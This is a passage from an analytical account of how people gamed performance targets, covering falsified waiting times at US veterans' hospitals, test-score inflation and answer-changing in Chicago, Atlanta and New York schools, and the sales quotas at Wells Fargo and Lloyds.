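The interviews would cost money, but NHS England already holds individual records matched to hospital visits, which it could use to look for patients who rejoined a list and for a jump at 18 weeks. Because this analysis would be cheap, NHS England's failure to publish one before the March deadline counts against it, especially after the warning in January 2025. The steps it took after the regulator's review count in its favour.

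Ministers oversaw this target but also had a stake in it, because they had asked voters to judge them by it. Their party was eager for the result. NHS England's *Non-compliance reports* (2026) record that an unpublished estimate of the 18-week figure for late March appeared on the Labour Party's Instagram account on 17 April 2026. Ministers clearly wanted a shorter list, and they presented its fall as evidence of better care without knowing how much of the fall was due to treatment. But there is no evidence that they wanted hospitals to remove people who needed care. If NHS England finds that many patients had to be referred again and the fee continues unchanged, it will be much harder to give ministers the benefit of the doubt.

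## Hidden waiting lists at US veterans' hospitals, 2014

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. Early in 2014 a whistleblower in Phoenix, Arizona, alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for an appointment at the VA hospital there. Investigators soon found false waiting times in Phoenix and at VA hospitals across the country. Four years earlier, headquarters had described many of the methods in a memo and told hospitals to stop using them.

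In 2011, senior officials set a goal of seeing patients within 14 days, and then based bonuses on meeting it, according to Associated Press' *US audit* (2014). Hospital directors' appraisals included the goal, and the directors passed it down to their staff. In Phoenix, doctors' performance pay depended partly on whether the hospital saw at least 40 per cent of new patients within 14 days.

### How a wait of eight weeks became zero

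For a patient already known to a clinic, the computer counted the wait from the "desired date":

reported wait = appointment date − desired date

Schedulers were supposed to ask patients when they wanted to be seen, regardless of which days were free, and enter that date. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), the internal watchdog's final report on Phoenix, many schedulers instead looked up the first free appointment and asked whether it would do. They then left the program and started again, entering that date as the desired one.

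Suppose a patient asks for 10 March and the first free appointment is on 5 May.

| What the scheduler enters | Desired date | Appointment | Reported wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day the patient asked for | 10 March | 5 May | 56 days |
| The first free day | 5 May | 5 May | 0 days |

The patient sees the doctor on the same day whatever desired date is recorded, so has no reason to notice if it is wrong. In Phoenix, 30 of the 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors whom investigators asked about this based the desired date on which appointments were available. The hospital's records showed no wait for 66 per cent of established patients' primary care appointments. Supervisors also handed out reports of appointments with waits of more than 14 days, and some schedulers "fixed" these by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date.

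A new patient's reported wait began only when a scheduler created the appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list, so delaying that step shortened it. If a patient phones on 3 March and a clerk keeps the request in a drawer until 28 April, an appointment on 5 May counts as a wait of 7 days instead of 63.

Some of this was habit. A scheduler in Durham, North Carolina, told the VA Office of Inspector General (2016) that in about 2006 or 2007, well before the 14-day goal, three people had taught her to enter the next available date. But the department had an earlier 30-day goal, which gave schedulers a similar reason to do it.

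### The missing patients in Phoenix

The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), compared official records with medical files for a sample of 226 new patients. The official records showed an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the medical files indicated 115 days. At least a quarter of the patients had received some other VA care in Phoenix, for example in the emergency room.

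About 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list in April 2014, and the interim report identified another 1,700 who should have been. By August the number left off had grown to more than 3,500. Some were on a computer-generated list of new enrollees that staff did not use, and others were on paper printouts or in unprocessed referrals. Clerks destroyed the printouts after dealing with them, so nobody can tell how many patients were left off earlier.

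Some of the suspicious evidence had an innocent explanation. National figures showed fewer than 300 people on the Phoenix list because of a data-entry problem. Dead patients reappeared on the list because an automatic routine reopened any entry that lacked a recorded date of death.

The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, had made access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal". She tracked it by the number of days until a doctor's third open appointment, a common measure in private medicine. The average for new patients fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 in August 2013. Staff achieved part of this drop by moving distant appointments forward, and much of the rest by putting new patients on the electronic list or holding their requests on paper, which left the doctors' calendars looking empty. About 1,200 people were on the electronic list that August. Because the list was the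 department's approved tool, even a clerk who followed the rules could make waits look shorter than they were.

Helman claimed that half of new patients were getting an appointment within 14 days. The inspector general estimated from a sample of records that the share was about 16 per cent, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Helman received an $8,495 bonus and a 1.5 per cent pay rise, but the department later took both back.

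Helman's managers had plenty of warning. In July 2013 an analyst wrote that it was "unethical and a disservice to our Veterans" to celebrate while people waited 6 to 20 weeks for someone to create their appointment. A colleague forwarded the message to Helman. In March 2014 a VA doctor in the Pacific Islands asked how Phoenix had cut new patients' waits from 238 days to 7. Christopher Burke, the head of primary care, wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" A month earlier, Burke had asked whether clerks had orders to avoid booking beyond 14 days. He was told no and blamed a badly managed list. Burke distrusted the figures but was unsure whether anyone had rigged them.

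### What happened to the patients

A VA call centre set out to contact 2,881 veterans in Phoenix. Eleven needed crisis or emergency services, 146 wanted an appointment within a week and 722 wanted one within a month. Callers tried about 1,000 veterans three times without reaching them. Of the 1,700 veterans in the interim report, 1,035 asked for appointments and got them, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA Acting Secretary* (2014).

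The whistleblower never gave investigators the names of the 40 veterans. The investigators found 40 patients who had died while on the official list between April 2013 and April 2014, and then widened the review to 3,409 patients. They found clinically significant delays in 28 cases, and six of those patients had died. Another 17 patients, 14 of whom had died, had received poor care unrelated to delays.

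The inspector general could not conclude that the lack of timely care had caused the deaths. Some patients on the primary care list were already seeing a specialist, so a death on the list was by itself weak evidence that delay was the cause. The reviewers still described all 45 cases as unacceptable lapses.

### The nationwide audit

In May 2014 the secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, ordered a system-wide audit. Teams of senior staff visited 731 hospitals and clinics in about three weeks and interviewed more than 3,700 people. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Access Audit* (2014) found that 13 per cent of schedulers had been told to enter a desired date other than the one the veteran asked for. At least one scheduler reported this at 76 per cent of the main facilities, counted together with their clinics, but more than a quarter of those interviewed reported it at only about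 one facility in seven.

PBS NewsHour's *More than one in 10 VA schedulers report they were told to* (2014) described these as instructions to falsify reports, a stronger claim than the audit supports. A doctor's preferred date could properly override a patient's, and the questionnaire did not separate such cases from dishonest ones. The figure could also be too low, because some employees feared they would be disciplined if they admitted breaking policy.

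Other answers are harder to explain away. Staff at 90 clinic sites said they had altered dates already in the system, nearly always on a supervisor's instructions. Staff at 24 sites reported feeling threatened or coerced. The auditors also concluded that the 14-day goal was "simply not attainable" because the department did not have enough appointments to offer. Schedulers rated that shortage a bigger obstacle than their training or the old software.

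### What headquarters knew

On 26 April 2010 William Schoenhard, the deputy under secretary for health operations, sent a memo to every regional director. He wrote that some facilities were using "gaming strategies" to improve their scores, and that "these practices will not be tolerated". An attachment listed more than a dozen such strategies, including leaving the scheduling program and re-entering the first free date as the one the patient wanted.

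It also explained how to detect nearly all of them. To catch false desired dates, a reviewer could compare the date in the scheduling system with the one in the doctor's notes. A quicker method was to check the clinic's calendar. If it was full for the next 30 days but the clinic reported seeing everyone within 30 days, the discrepancy needed an explanation.

Headquarters had heard about the problem long before that. The inspector general published 20 reports on waiting times and access between July 2005 and May 2014. The secretary himself requested the first of these audits. It examined 1,104 appointments, and the VA Office of Inspector General (2007) described it to Congress. In 2008 the inspector general found that altering appointments to avoid long waits had been accepted practice in Phoenix, and that some employees there still did it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which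 audits federal agencies for Congress, also gave a warning in *VA Health Care* (2012).

| Year | Warning | What the department did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Electronic lists might omit up to 10,000 veterans | Later set up training and audits of schedulers |
| 2007 | Scheduling data still inaccurate | Disputed the finding and cited patients' preferences |
| 2008 | One region's waits unreliable; routine testing recommended | Rejected all nine recommendations |
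| 2010 | Schoenhard's memorandum | Required yearly audits and certificates of compliance |
| 2012 | GAO called reported waits unreliable | Waived the certificates for 2013 |

The last row is the most damaging. From June 2010 each hospital director had to certify every year that the hospital followed the scheduling rules. In May 2013 the deputy under secretary's office, which had issued the ban, waived the requirement. An official who was present told the inspector general that directors had resisted signing because they feared that investigators might later find their certified results inaccurate. Headquarters could have responded by checking the figures, but it let the hospitals assess themselves with a checklist. Of the 128 that replied, 115, including Phoenix, reported that they identified and avoided improper scheduling.

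The scheduling software could also have recorded who changed what, but parts of this audit trail were switched off. The department turned it on nationwide soon after the inspector general asked it to in 2014.

### Forbidden, known and left unchecked

Headquarters officially opposed the gaming, since it knew the methods and had banned them. But the national commander of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, argued in the Legion's *VA memo warned of ‘gaming strategies’* that headquarters had long known about the practices and had "done nothing to effectively eliminate" them.

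Whether headquarters used the easy checks available to it decides between these views. It had a list of tricks and a method for catching most of them, and its own watchdog had recommended routine testing two years before the memorandum. It required audits for a time, so it was probably serious about the ban in 2010. But by May 2013 it had dropped the certificates because honest answers might cause trouble. From then on it counts as having wanted the gaming, but only in the sense that it avoided finding out how much there was. There is no evidence that officials in Washington told anyone to falsify a date.

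The Veterans Health Administration had something to gain from not checking its waiting-time figures, because it reported its performance to Congress. For 2011 it claimed that 95 per cent of new mental health patients had received a full evaluation within 14 days. The inspector general calculated 49 per cent from the same information.

A more charitable explanation is muddle, which could account for many individual errors and for slow progress after 2005, but not for the decision to waive a certificate that directors were afraid to sign. The department had spent more than $75 million on replacement scheduling software that never worked, and only about half of Phoenix's primary care schedulers had finished their compulsory training. GAO's *Managing Risks and Improving VA Health Care* attributes some of the wrong dates to unclear policies.

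Attitudes differed further down the hierarchy. The leaders in Phoenix wanted the gaming. They knew that staff were using improper methods, and they publicised the results. Helman had told supervisors in 2012 to report anyone who asked them to break the rules, herself included, but she took credit for figures that her staff had challenged. The regional office came closer to opposing the gaming. It found violations in January 2012 and May 2013 and demanded monthly progress reports, though Phoenix still did not fully comply in July 2014. The regional team that visited in 2013 complained that a Phoenix manager's close supervision had limited its review, which suggests that concealment began with the hospital hiding information from the region.

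### After the scandal

Shinseki resigned two days after the interim report. The department removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts and suspended that year's executive bonuses. In August 2014 President Barack Obama signed the Veterans Access, Choice, and Accountability Act. It allowed veterans who faced long waits or lived far from a VA facility to use private doctors, made senior executives easier to dismiss, and barred the department from using waiting-time goals to decide managers' bonuses. The department dismissed Helman that November. A judge upheld the decision because of gifts she had failed to disclose, not because of the waiting lists.

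These changes went further than the usual dismissals because they removed the reward for a low figure. But the figures were still unreliable, because the department counted only part of each wait. At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, members heard that GAO had found waits of between 22 and 71 days for new patients at six facilities, while the new secretary was citing an average of 5 days.

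The department also withdrew its scheduling policy in 2014 and replaced it with a series of memos. Debra Draper, GAO's director for health care, said in Federal News Network's *GAO’s veteran wait time reports differ vastly from VA’s* that staff found the memos very confusing. In 2017 the department opened a website where veterans could look up average waits at their local hospital. Draper later told a House committee that the data were still not reliable, according to Health Data Management's *GAO calls into question reliability of VA wait-time data*. Her testimony is several years old, so it doesn't show whether the current figures are more reliable.

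## Teaching to the test and changing answers in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required American states to test pupils in grades three to eight every year and to judge schools by the results. Schools that repeatedly fell short could lose their staff or close. Teachers can raise scores by spending more time on what the test covers. This falsifies nothing, whereas the veterans' hospital schedulers entered false dates. Some teachers and principals also changed pupils' answers, which broke the rules everywhere.

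In 1996, before the federal law, Chicago became the first large American city to attach serious consequences to a test, the multiple-choice Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Pupils in grades three, six and eight who scored below a minimum in reading or maths had to attend summer school, and most of those who failed again repeated the year. Schools where fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national average in reading went on probation, which put the jobs of their teachers and principals at risk. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 pupils were on probation.

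### Drilling, dropping subjects and choosing pupils

Teachers in Chicago appear to have drilled the maths skills that the test covered most heavily. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared pupils who answered the same questions in 1994, 1996 and 1998. Under the new policy, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on harder ones such as estimation and word problems.

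In reading, the gains did not vary by type of question, but they were larger near the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test, compared with 3.6 points on the first fifth, which suggests that pupils were concentrating for longer. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, but random guessing could explain at most 10 to 15 per cent of the overall gains.

Science and social studies scores had no consequences for anyone, but they still rose a quarter to a half as much as scores in maths and reading. The weakest pupils gained least in science and social studies, perhaps because schools moved these pupils' time to maths and reading. Jacob cites similar evidence from Kentucky, where a survey by Koretz and Barron (1998) found that elementary teachers shifted time between maths and science according to which subject the state tested in their grade.

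Schools could also change who took the test. The share of Chicago pupils in special education, many of whose scores did not count, rose from 11.6 to 13.9 per cent. More pupils repeated a year in grades where the promotion rule did not apply, which gave them longer to prepare for the grades where it did. Some of these children may have needed the extra help or the extra year, and the records do not show which ones teachers moved to protect the school's average.

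A pass mark gives teachers a reason to concentrate on pupils just below it. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied Chicago pupils after the 1996 policy and again after the federal law took effect in 2002. Scores rose among children in the middle of the range. The least advantaged pupils scored no higher than before in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of pass mark determines how teachers divide their time between children of different abilities.

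Jacob found less evidence of this targeting. Pupils between the 10th and 50th percentiles nationally gained more than classmates above or below them, but a child's school mattered more. In sixth-grade maths, pupils in the weakest schools gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than similar pupils in the strongest schools. It seems more likely that whole schools changed how they taught than that teachers picked out individual children. A school on probation could do both, so the two findings are compatible. Neglecting the weakest pupils is the clearer case of gaming, since the policies were supposed to help them.

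### Score inflation

If higher scores reflect what pupils have learned, most of the improvement should also appear on a different test of the same subject. Researchers call the shortfall *score inflation*:

inflation = gain on the test with consequences − gain on a test without them

Both gains have to be in the same units, usually standard deviations. A gain of 0.35 standard deviations would move a pupil from the exact middle of the original group to above about 64 per cent of it.

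Daniel Koretz, an American expert on testing, did much of the early work. In a 1991 study, he and his colleagues examined a large school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-grade maths scores dropped by about half a school year when the test changed, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new one. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, which no longer had any reason to prepare for it. These pupils scored about half a school year below those who had taken it when it counted. The recovery on the new test had therefore come largely from familiarity with it rather than better maths.

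The National Assessment of Educational Progress is a more convenient comparison. Its own staff give the test to a random sample of pupils across the country, and no school gains or loses by the result. Koretz and Barron found that Kentucky's gains in maths between 1992 and 1996 were roughly four times as large on the state's test as on the national one. Jacob later made the same comparison in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* and found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

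In Chicago, Iowa test results improved by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading, relative to other large Midwestern cities without such a policy. Jacob found no comparable jump on the Illinois state test, which Chicago pupils also took. After he allowed for earlier trends and changes in the mix of pupils, the policy's estimated effect on the state test was slightly negative.

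This gap may not all be inflation. The state test had fewer plain computation questions, so a real improvement in computation would show up less on it. It also carried some consequences before 1996, because newspapers used it to rank schools and the state began putting weak schools on a watch list in 1995. Chicago's teachers may have been preparing pupils for the state test and then switched to the Iowa test when the city raised the stakes, which would have held back scores on the state test.

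State test scores in Chicago kept rising, so there is no sign that pupils got worse at other skills as they got better at computation. How much of the improvement was worthwhile depends on how much one values computation compared with the skills that the Iowa test neglected. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, teachers shifted effort towards the measured task but did not abandon the unmeasured one.

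### Whether officials wanted to know

Chicago's officials had the results of both tests and could have compared them with little effort, but they would have seen scores rising on both. Jacob found the inflation only by comparing Chicago with its own earlier trend and with other cities in Illinois, and an official could easily have failed to think of that. The officials probably missed the inflation, at least in the early years.

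State officials have less excuse for missing score inflation. Since 2003 federal law has required every state to take part in the national test every two years, and the results are public, so anyone can compare them with the state's own scores. But the law set no penalty for a large gap between the two, and a governor or state superintendent who announced one would have cast doubt on their own record. The district in Koretz's 1991 experiment let researchers in only on condition of anonymity, so its officials were willing to learn about the inflation but did not want parents and voters to hear about it.

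By the late 1990s, enough research had been published that state education departments could hardly have been unaware of the problem. Departments that kept celebrating their own scores without mentioning the national test count as having wanted the inflation, in the weak sense that they avoided finding out how large it was. This is an inference from what they failed to do. Many officials may also have thought the tests were meant to encourage extra practice in computation, and so not have seen it as gaming.

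### How to detect altered answers

Changing answers differs from teaching to the test because no official could mistake it for teaching. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for it in the answers that every Chicago pupil in grades three to eight gave to each question of the Iowa test between 1993 and 2000. Jacob and Levitt did not have the answer sheets, so they could not look for rubbed-out pencil marks and combined two kinds of statistical evidence about each class.

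One was a large jump in scores followed by a poor result the next year. Pupils keep most of what a good teacher has taught them, but they lose the benefit of altered answers as soon as they move to an honest classroom. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its gain this year, and again by what the same pupils gained the following year, and calculated

score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

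A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5. A class at the 95th percentile one year whose pupils fall to the 10th the next scores about 1.71 (0.90 + 0.81).

The other evidence was odd patterns in the answers. A teacher in a hurry tends to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block least likely to occur by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their other scores. They also checked how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, whether they matched much more closely on some questions than on others, and whether the class got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

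Either signal could have an innocent cause. A class might have an inspiring teacher, or a teacher who had covered one topic thoroughly. But in honest classes the two signals have very little to do with each other, so finding them together is revealing. Suppose that 50 classes have highly suspicious answers, and that one class in ten has a jump and a fall for innocent reasons. About five of the 50 should show a jump and a fall by chance. If 30 do, the extra 25 point to cheating. (These figures are invented.)

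Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method cannot detect a teacher who allows extra time, and when they tested it by altering some answers themselves, it missed many moderate cases. The best confirmation came when Chicago's school authorities let them retest some of the classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the others kept their gains.

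After 1996 cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes, but not in average or better ones, where the new policy was less of a threat. It was also less common in classes with many special education or bilingual pupils whose scores did not count. Jacob and Levitt treat this as evidence that teachers respond to incentives, which it is, but it doesn't show whose interests the teachers had in mind. The policy threatened schools with probation and weak pupils with repeating a year, and pupils whose scores did not count towards probation were also exempt from repeating. A teacher who changed answers might therefore have been protecting their own job or trying to keep a pupil from being held back.

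Cheating increased, but Jacob reports an estimate that it accounted for an extremely small part of the rise in Chicago's scores after 1996. Legal methods such as drilling therefore distorted the city's results far more than cheating did.

### Rising targets in Atlanta

Cheating in Atlanta was on a much larger scale. Beverly Hall became superintendent in 1999 and ran the district of about 50,000 pupils largely by its results on the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test, Georgia's annual multiple-choice exam. Scores climbed for a decade, and in 2009 a national association of school administrators named her superintendent of the year. In 2010 Governor Sonny Perdue appointed special investigators to work with state police agents. They conducted more than 2,100 interviews and reported in June 2011.

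In *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. The evidence against the rest varied. Six principals refused to answer questions, which Georgia's civil law allows investigators to treat as an implied admission. The 178 also include principals who may only have failed to notice what their staff were doing. But the investigators thought that many more people had cheated than they could identify.

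Hall's administration set targets for every school and grade, on top of the federal ones. If 60 per cent of last year's fourth graders had met the standard in maths, 63 per cent of this year's might have to meet it, even if they were a weaker group. The lowest-scoring schools had to improve fastest. Because each target started from the previous year's scores, schools that cheated had to cheat more every year.

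A school that met 70 per cent of its targets earned bonuses of between $50 and $2,000 for every employee, including bus drivers. At a compulsory annual ceremony in the Georgia Dome, its staff sat on the stadium floor, while staff from failing schools sat in the highest seats. The investigators thought fear mattered far more than the money. Hall said she would replace any principal who missed the targets for three years, and she replaced 90 per cent of the district's principals during her tenure. Principals put pressure on teachers in turn, and one made a teacher whose pupils had low scores crawl under a table at a staff meeting.

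Some teachers read out answers or pointed to them during the test, and others altered the answer sheets afterwards. Samuels (2011) writes in *Report Details 'Culture of Cheating' in Atlanta Schools* that teachers from one school took answer sheets to a colleague's home for a weekend "changing party", and that a testing coordinator saw her principal altering sheets while wearing gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints.

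### Counting the erasures

The statistical evidence came from scanners that can detect erased answers. On a test of 40 questions, a pupil typically changes only one or two wrong answers to right ones. In some Atlanta classes the average was 15. The state's analysis flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the Georgia average. If class averages followed a bell curve, about one class in 740 would be flagged by chance.

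In 2009, 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools had more than a fifth of their classes flagged, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia. The state sent monitors to some Atlanta schools for the 2010 test, and the number of flagged classes fell sharply.

| School | Classes flagged in 2009 | Classes flagged in 2010 | State monitors in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks Middle | 89.5% | 4.0% | Not specified |
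| Cook Elementary | 40.7% | 5.0% | Yes |
| BEST Academy | 3.9% | 19.4% | No |

Several principals said the fall happened because the publicity had made pupils afraid to rub anything out. The last two rows make this hard to believe. Between the two tests, the district moved Cook's principal, who the investigators found had coordinated cheating there, to BEST Academy. Flagged classes became less common at Cook and more common at BEST Academy, although pupils at both schools had heard the same news. This compares only two schools, and Wilson and colleagues warn that a high count did not prove that a class's own teacher had cheated, because other staff sometimes altered the sheets without the teacher's knowledge.

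### Warnings that reached the superintendent

In 2001 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution questioned large jumps in fourth-grade scores. The district credited better teaching and did not investigate. In December 2005 and January 2006 Hall received complaints about Parks Middle School and its principal, Christopher Waller. One was an anonymous letter that accused Waller of pressuring teachers to cheat on the coming test.

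The district hired an outside investigator, Reginal Dukes, who reported in May 2006 that Parks pupils had been coached in advance on the topic of that year's state writing exam. That spring, the share of the school's eighth graders passing maths rose from 24 to 86 per cent. Dukes said that he had explained his findings to Hall in person and that she had asked whether he had direct proof. Hall denied being at the meeting, although his billing records listed her. The district acted on part of his findings by ending its business with a tutoring company in which Waller had a financial interest. But it did nothing about the cheating, and Hall continued to present Parks as a model school.

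People lower down who objected often suffered for it. In 2009 a test monitor, Jackie Boyce, wrote on the official form that he had seen teachers pointing out answers. His regional director gave him a blank form and told him to leave this out, because the public could ask to see the form. When he reported that pupils at another school had told him their teacher gave them the answers, she accused him of coercing the children and put a reprimand in his file. Michael Milstead, a middle school principal, noticed that pupils arrived with high scores but were several years behind. He raised this at a meeting in 2008, and another regional director later told him the district no longer needed him.

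Wilson and colleagues concluded that Hall and her senior staff "knew, or should have known" about the cheating. The phrase could mean that they wanted it or that they missed it through incompetence. One detail suggests that Hall deliberately avoided finding out. The district's chief lawyer told the investigators that one of her main duties was to provide Hall with "deniability". The investigators took this to mean shielding Hall from responsibility for difficult decisions. That differs slightly from keeping her ignorant of cheating, but it would have had much the same effect.

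### An inquiry that the district helped to write

The way Hall's administration handled the evidence after 2008 is more damaging, because by then state officials were asking questions. In July 2009 Hall signed a letter telling them that an investigation of altered answers at Deerwood Academy was complete and had found no evidence of cheating. The lawyer conducting the investigation had not finished, and had told Hall's deputy so. Hall later said her aides had assured her the letter was accurate.

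That autumn the newspaper reported suspicious scores at a dozen schools, and Hall promised to publish reports by two outside experts. One spent 30 to 45 minutes in each school and wrote favourably about the teaching without watching any lessons. The district put his report on its website. The other, Andrew Porter of the University of Pennsylvania, found that the changes in scores were highly unusual and that cheating could explain them. The district did not publish his report. Hall deleted her copy, and the district told the newspaper that it did not have one.

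In February 2010 Governor Perdue ordered 35 districts to explain their erasures, and 33 of them did so adequately. Atlanta's school board appointed a commission made up mostly of business leaders. Vogell (2010), in *APS suppressed scandal*, used public records requests to obtain drafts of the commission's report. According to a June draft, someone might have manipulated scores at 41 of 58 schools. After consulting district officials, the report's writers reduced the number to 12. District officials also led or sat in on most of the teacher interviews, and nobody confessed.

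The commission had collected 51 allegations against employees. It reported all of them except the first, an anonymous caller's claim that Hall had known of cheating since 2000. That claim disappeared within five days of a meeting in Hall's office. The commission's chairman told Vogell that the claim was broad and vague and that members had debated whether to include it. An anonymous accusation is weak evidence, so leaving it out was defensible by itself. The number of schools may also have been smaller partly because the commission's statistical consultants had set out to find only the worst cases. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for consulting the district about how many of its own schools had cheated.

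### Hall's denial, the national test and the trials

Hall always denied knowing about widespread cheating. *State Investigation Reveals Widespread Cheating in Atlanta Schools* (Samuels, 2011) quotes a statement from her lawyer that neither she nor her staff knew or should have known of it. He also argued that the investigators had relied on "selective, circumstantial evidence". His argument had some merit, because they produced no document in which Hall ordered or approved cheating.

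Some of the progress in Atlanta's schools was probably genuine, as it was in English hospitals. The district's scores also rose on the national test, which the state's investigators never suggested anyone had tampered with. But the district's gains don't show that the results were genuine at a school where the pass rate rose by 62 points in a year, and false scores did harm even where average standards were going up. Children who appeared to have passed missed the extra teaching they were entitled to, and, according to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), parents lost sight of how their children were doing.

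In 2013 a grand jury indicted Hall and 34 other educators. Most pleaded guilty. Twelve went on trial, and in April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering. The judge sentenced three regional directors to seven years in prison but soon reduced this to three years. Hall had been too ill to stand trial and died of cancer in March 2015, so no court decided what she knew.

### Marks that teachers raised to help pupils

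The Atlanta investigators blamed targets for the cheating, but Hall's interim successor, Erroll Davis, said that pressure to perform did not make people cheat. Teachers in New York raised marks both with and without targets to meet, so comparing the two situations is one way to examine whether targets cause cheating.

Pupils in New York State have to pass the Regents exams to graduate from high school. For many years teachers marked the papers at their own schools, and the state required them to re-mark maths and science papers that fell just short of a pass. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010 and found far too few scores just below the pass mark and far too many just above it, a pattern similar to that in the English ambulance times. They estimated that teachers had raised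 about 40 per cent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

Dee and colleagues found that teachers raised marks about as often before the city began to grade schools on their results as afterwards, and that staff bonuses made little difference. They concluded that teachers mostly wanted to help pupils who had come close to passing, rather than to meet targets. The practice ended after the state banned the second marking in 2011 and the city stopped letting schools mark their own exams.

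Raising marks out of kindness had mixed results. A raised mark increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that it helped weaker pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, but that stronger pupils moved on without mastering the basics and would have done better to retake the exam.

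Targets seem to explain organised cheating much better than they explain lenient marking, so the New York findings don't rule out targets as a cause of the cheating in Atlanta. A teacher can add a mark or two to an essay just by reading it generously, but altering 15 answers per child takes planning and a reason to run the risk. Nearly all the teachers who confessed in Atlanta mentioned the pressure to meet targets. They had an interest in saying so, but cheating also rose in Chicago when the stakes rose, and only in the classes most exposed to them.

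### Teachers, principals, districts and states

Teachers were mainly agents, but they also judged their pupils. In New York, they wanted the marks raised because they would rather see a pupil graduate than fail by a point or two. In Atlanta, many took part out of fear, and some of those who refused or complained lost their jobs.

Principals in Atlanta's worst schools wanted the cheating and in several cases organised it. Armstead Salters, the longtime head of Gideons Elementary, told his teachers to say they knew nothing and "just stick to the story". The principals hid the cheating from the state and from parents, but apparently felt little need to hide it from the regional directors, who punished people who reported it. Milstead, also a principal, objected and suffered for it.

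Chicago gave Jacob and Levitt its data and let them retest suspected classes, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted the cheating. It had probably missed most of the cheating until then, although a retest of 40 Chicago schools in the mid-1980s had given it reason to suspect some by exposing false scores. Atlanta's leaders, by contrast, ignored warnings, withheld an expert's report and told the state that an unfinished investigation had cleared a school. This suggests that Hall's administration wanted the cheating, at least in the sense that it chose not to find out. No one has proved that Hall herself knew.

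Georgia's officials opposed the cheating once they had looked for it. They analysed the erasures, sent in monitors and rejected Atlanta's own inquiry. They had missed it for most of the decade before that, and could have caught it sooner. Jacob and Levitt describe how the company scoring a Connecticut school's tests exposed cheating there in 1996 by counting erasures, five years before the first suspicious results in Atlanta. New York's officials could have done something even simpler and charted the scores, which would have shown the gap below the pass mark. Their own rule about marking papers again had helped to create that gap.

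After the scandal, Atlanta's school board introduced annual ethics training and automatic investigations of schools whose scores rose unusually fast. Gregory Cizek, a testing expert who had helped the state investigators, told Samuels that states should go further and make an independent body with no stake in the results responsible for policing tests, instead of their own education departments.

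## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo and Lloyds

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, gave its branch staff quotas for selling extra products to existing customers. Many staff met the quotas by opening accounts that customers did not need or had never asked for. The risk officer responsible for policing this reported to the executive who set the quotas. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties and $5 million to customers, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo’s long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025). Over the previous five years it had dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules.

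Three years earlier, a British regulator had fined Lloyds over bonus schemes that encouraged branch advisers to sell customers unsuitable insurance and investments. Lloyds earned a commission on a bad sale, whereas Wells Fargo usually earned nothing from a fake account, so managers at the two banks had different reasons for not checking sales.

Most of the detail about Wells Fargo comes from two documents. Four of the bank's independent directors, helped by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, produced its *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, accuses five former executives of misconduct. The notice is a prosecutor's case, but it draws on sworn testimony that the directors did not have.

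### Eight products for every customer

Wells Fargo took up cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, from Norwest, a bank it merged with in 1998. By 2002 its stated goal was at least eight products per customer. It told investors how many products it sold per household, called the cross-sell ratio, as a guide to future revenue. The ratio was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

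Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's branches from 2002 and its retail division, the Community Bank, from 2007. She and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the sales goals. According to the OCC, the bank raised the goals every year from 2002 to 2013, expecting sales to grow by at least 10 per cent a year. When one manager proposed 4 per cent in 2002, Tolstedt asked for 10 to 15 per cent.

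This was a severe form of the ratchet effect, because each year's sales included accounts that nobody used. Regional managers called these accounts "junk" and complained that they had to sell more junk each year to beat the previous year's total. Executives called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to reach them.

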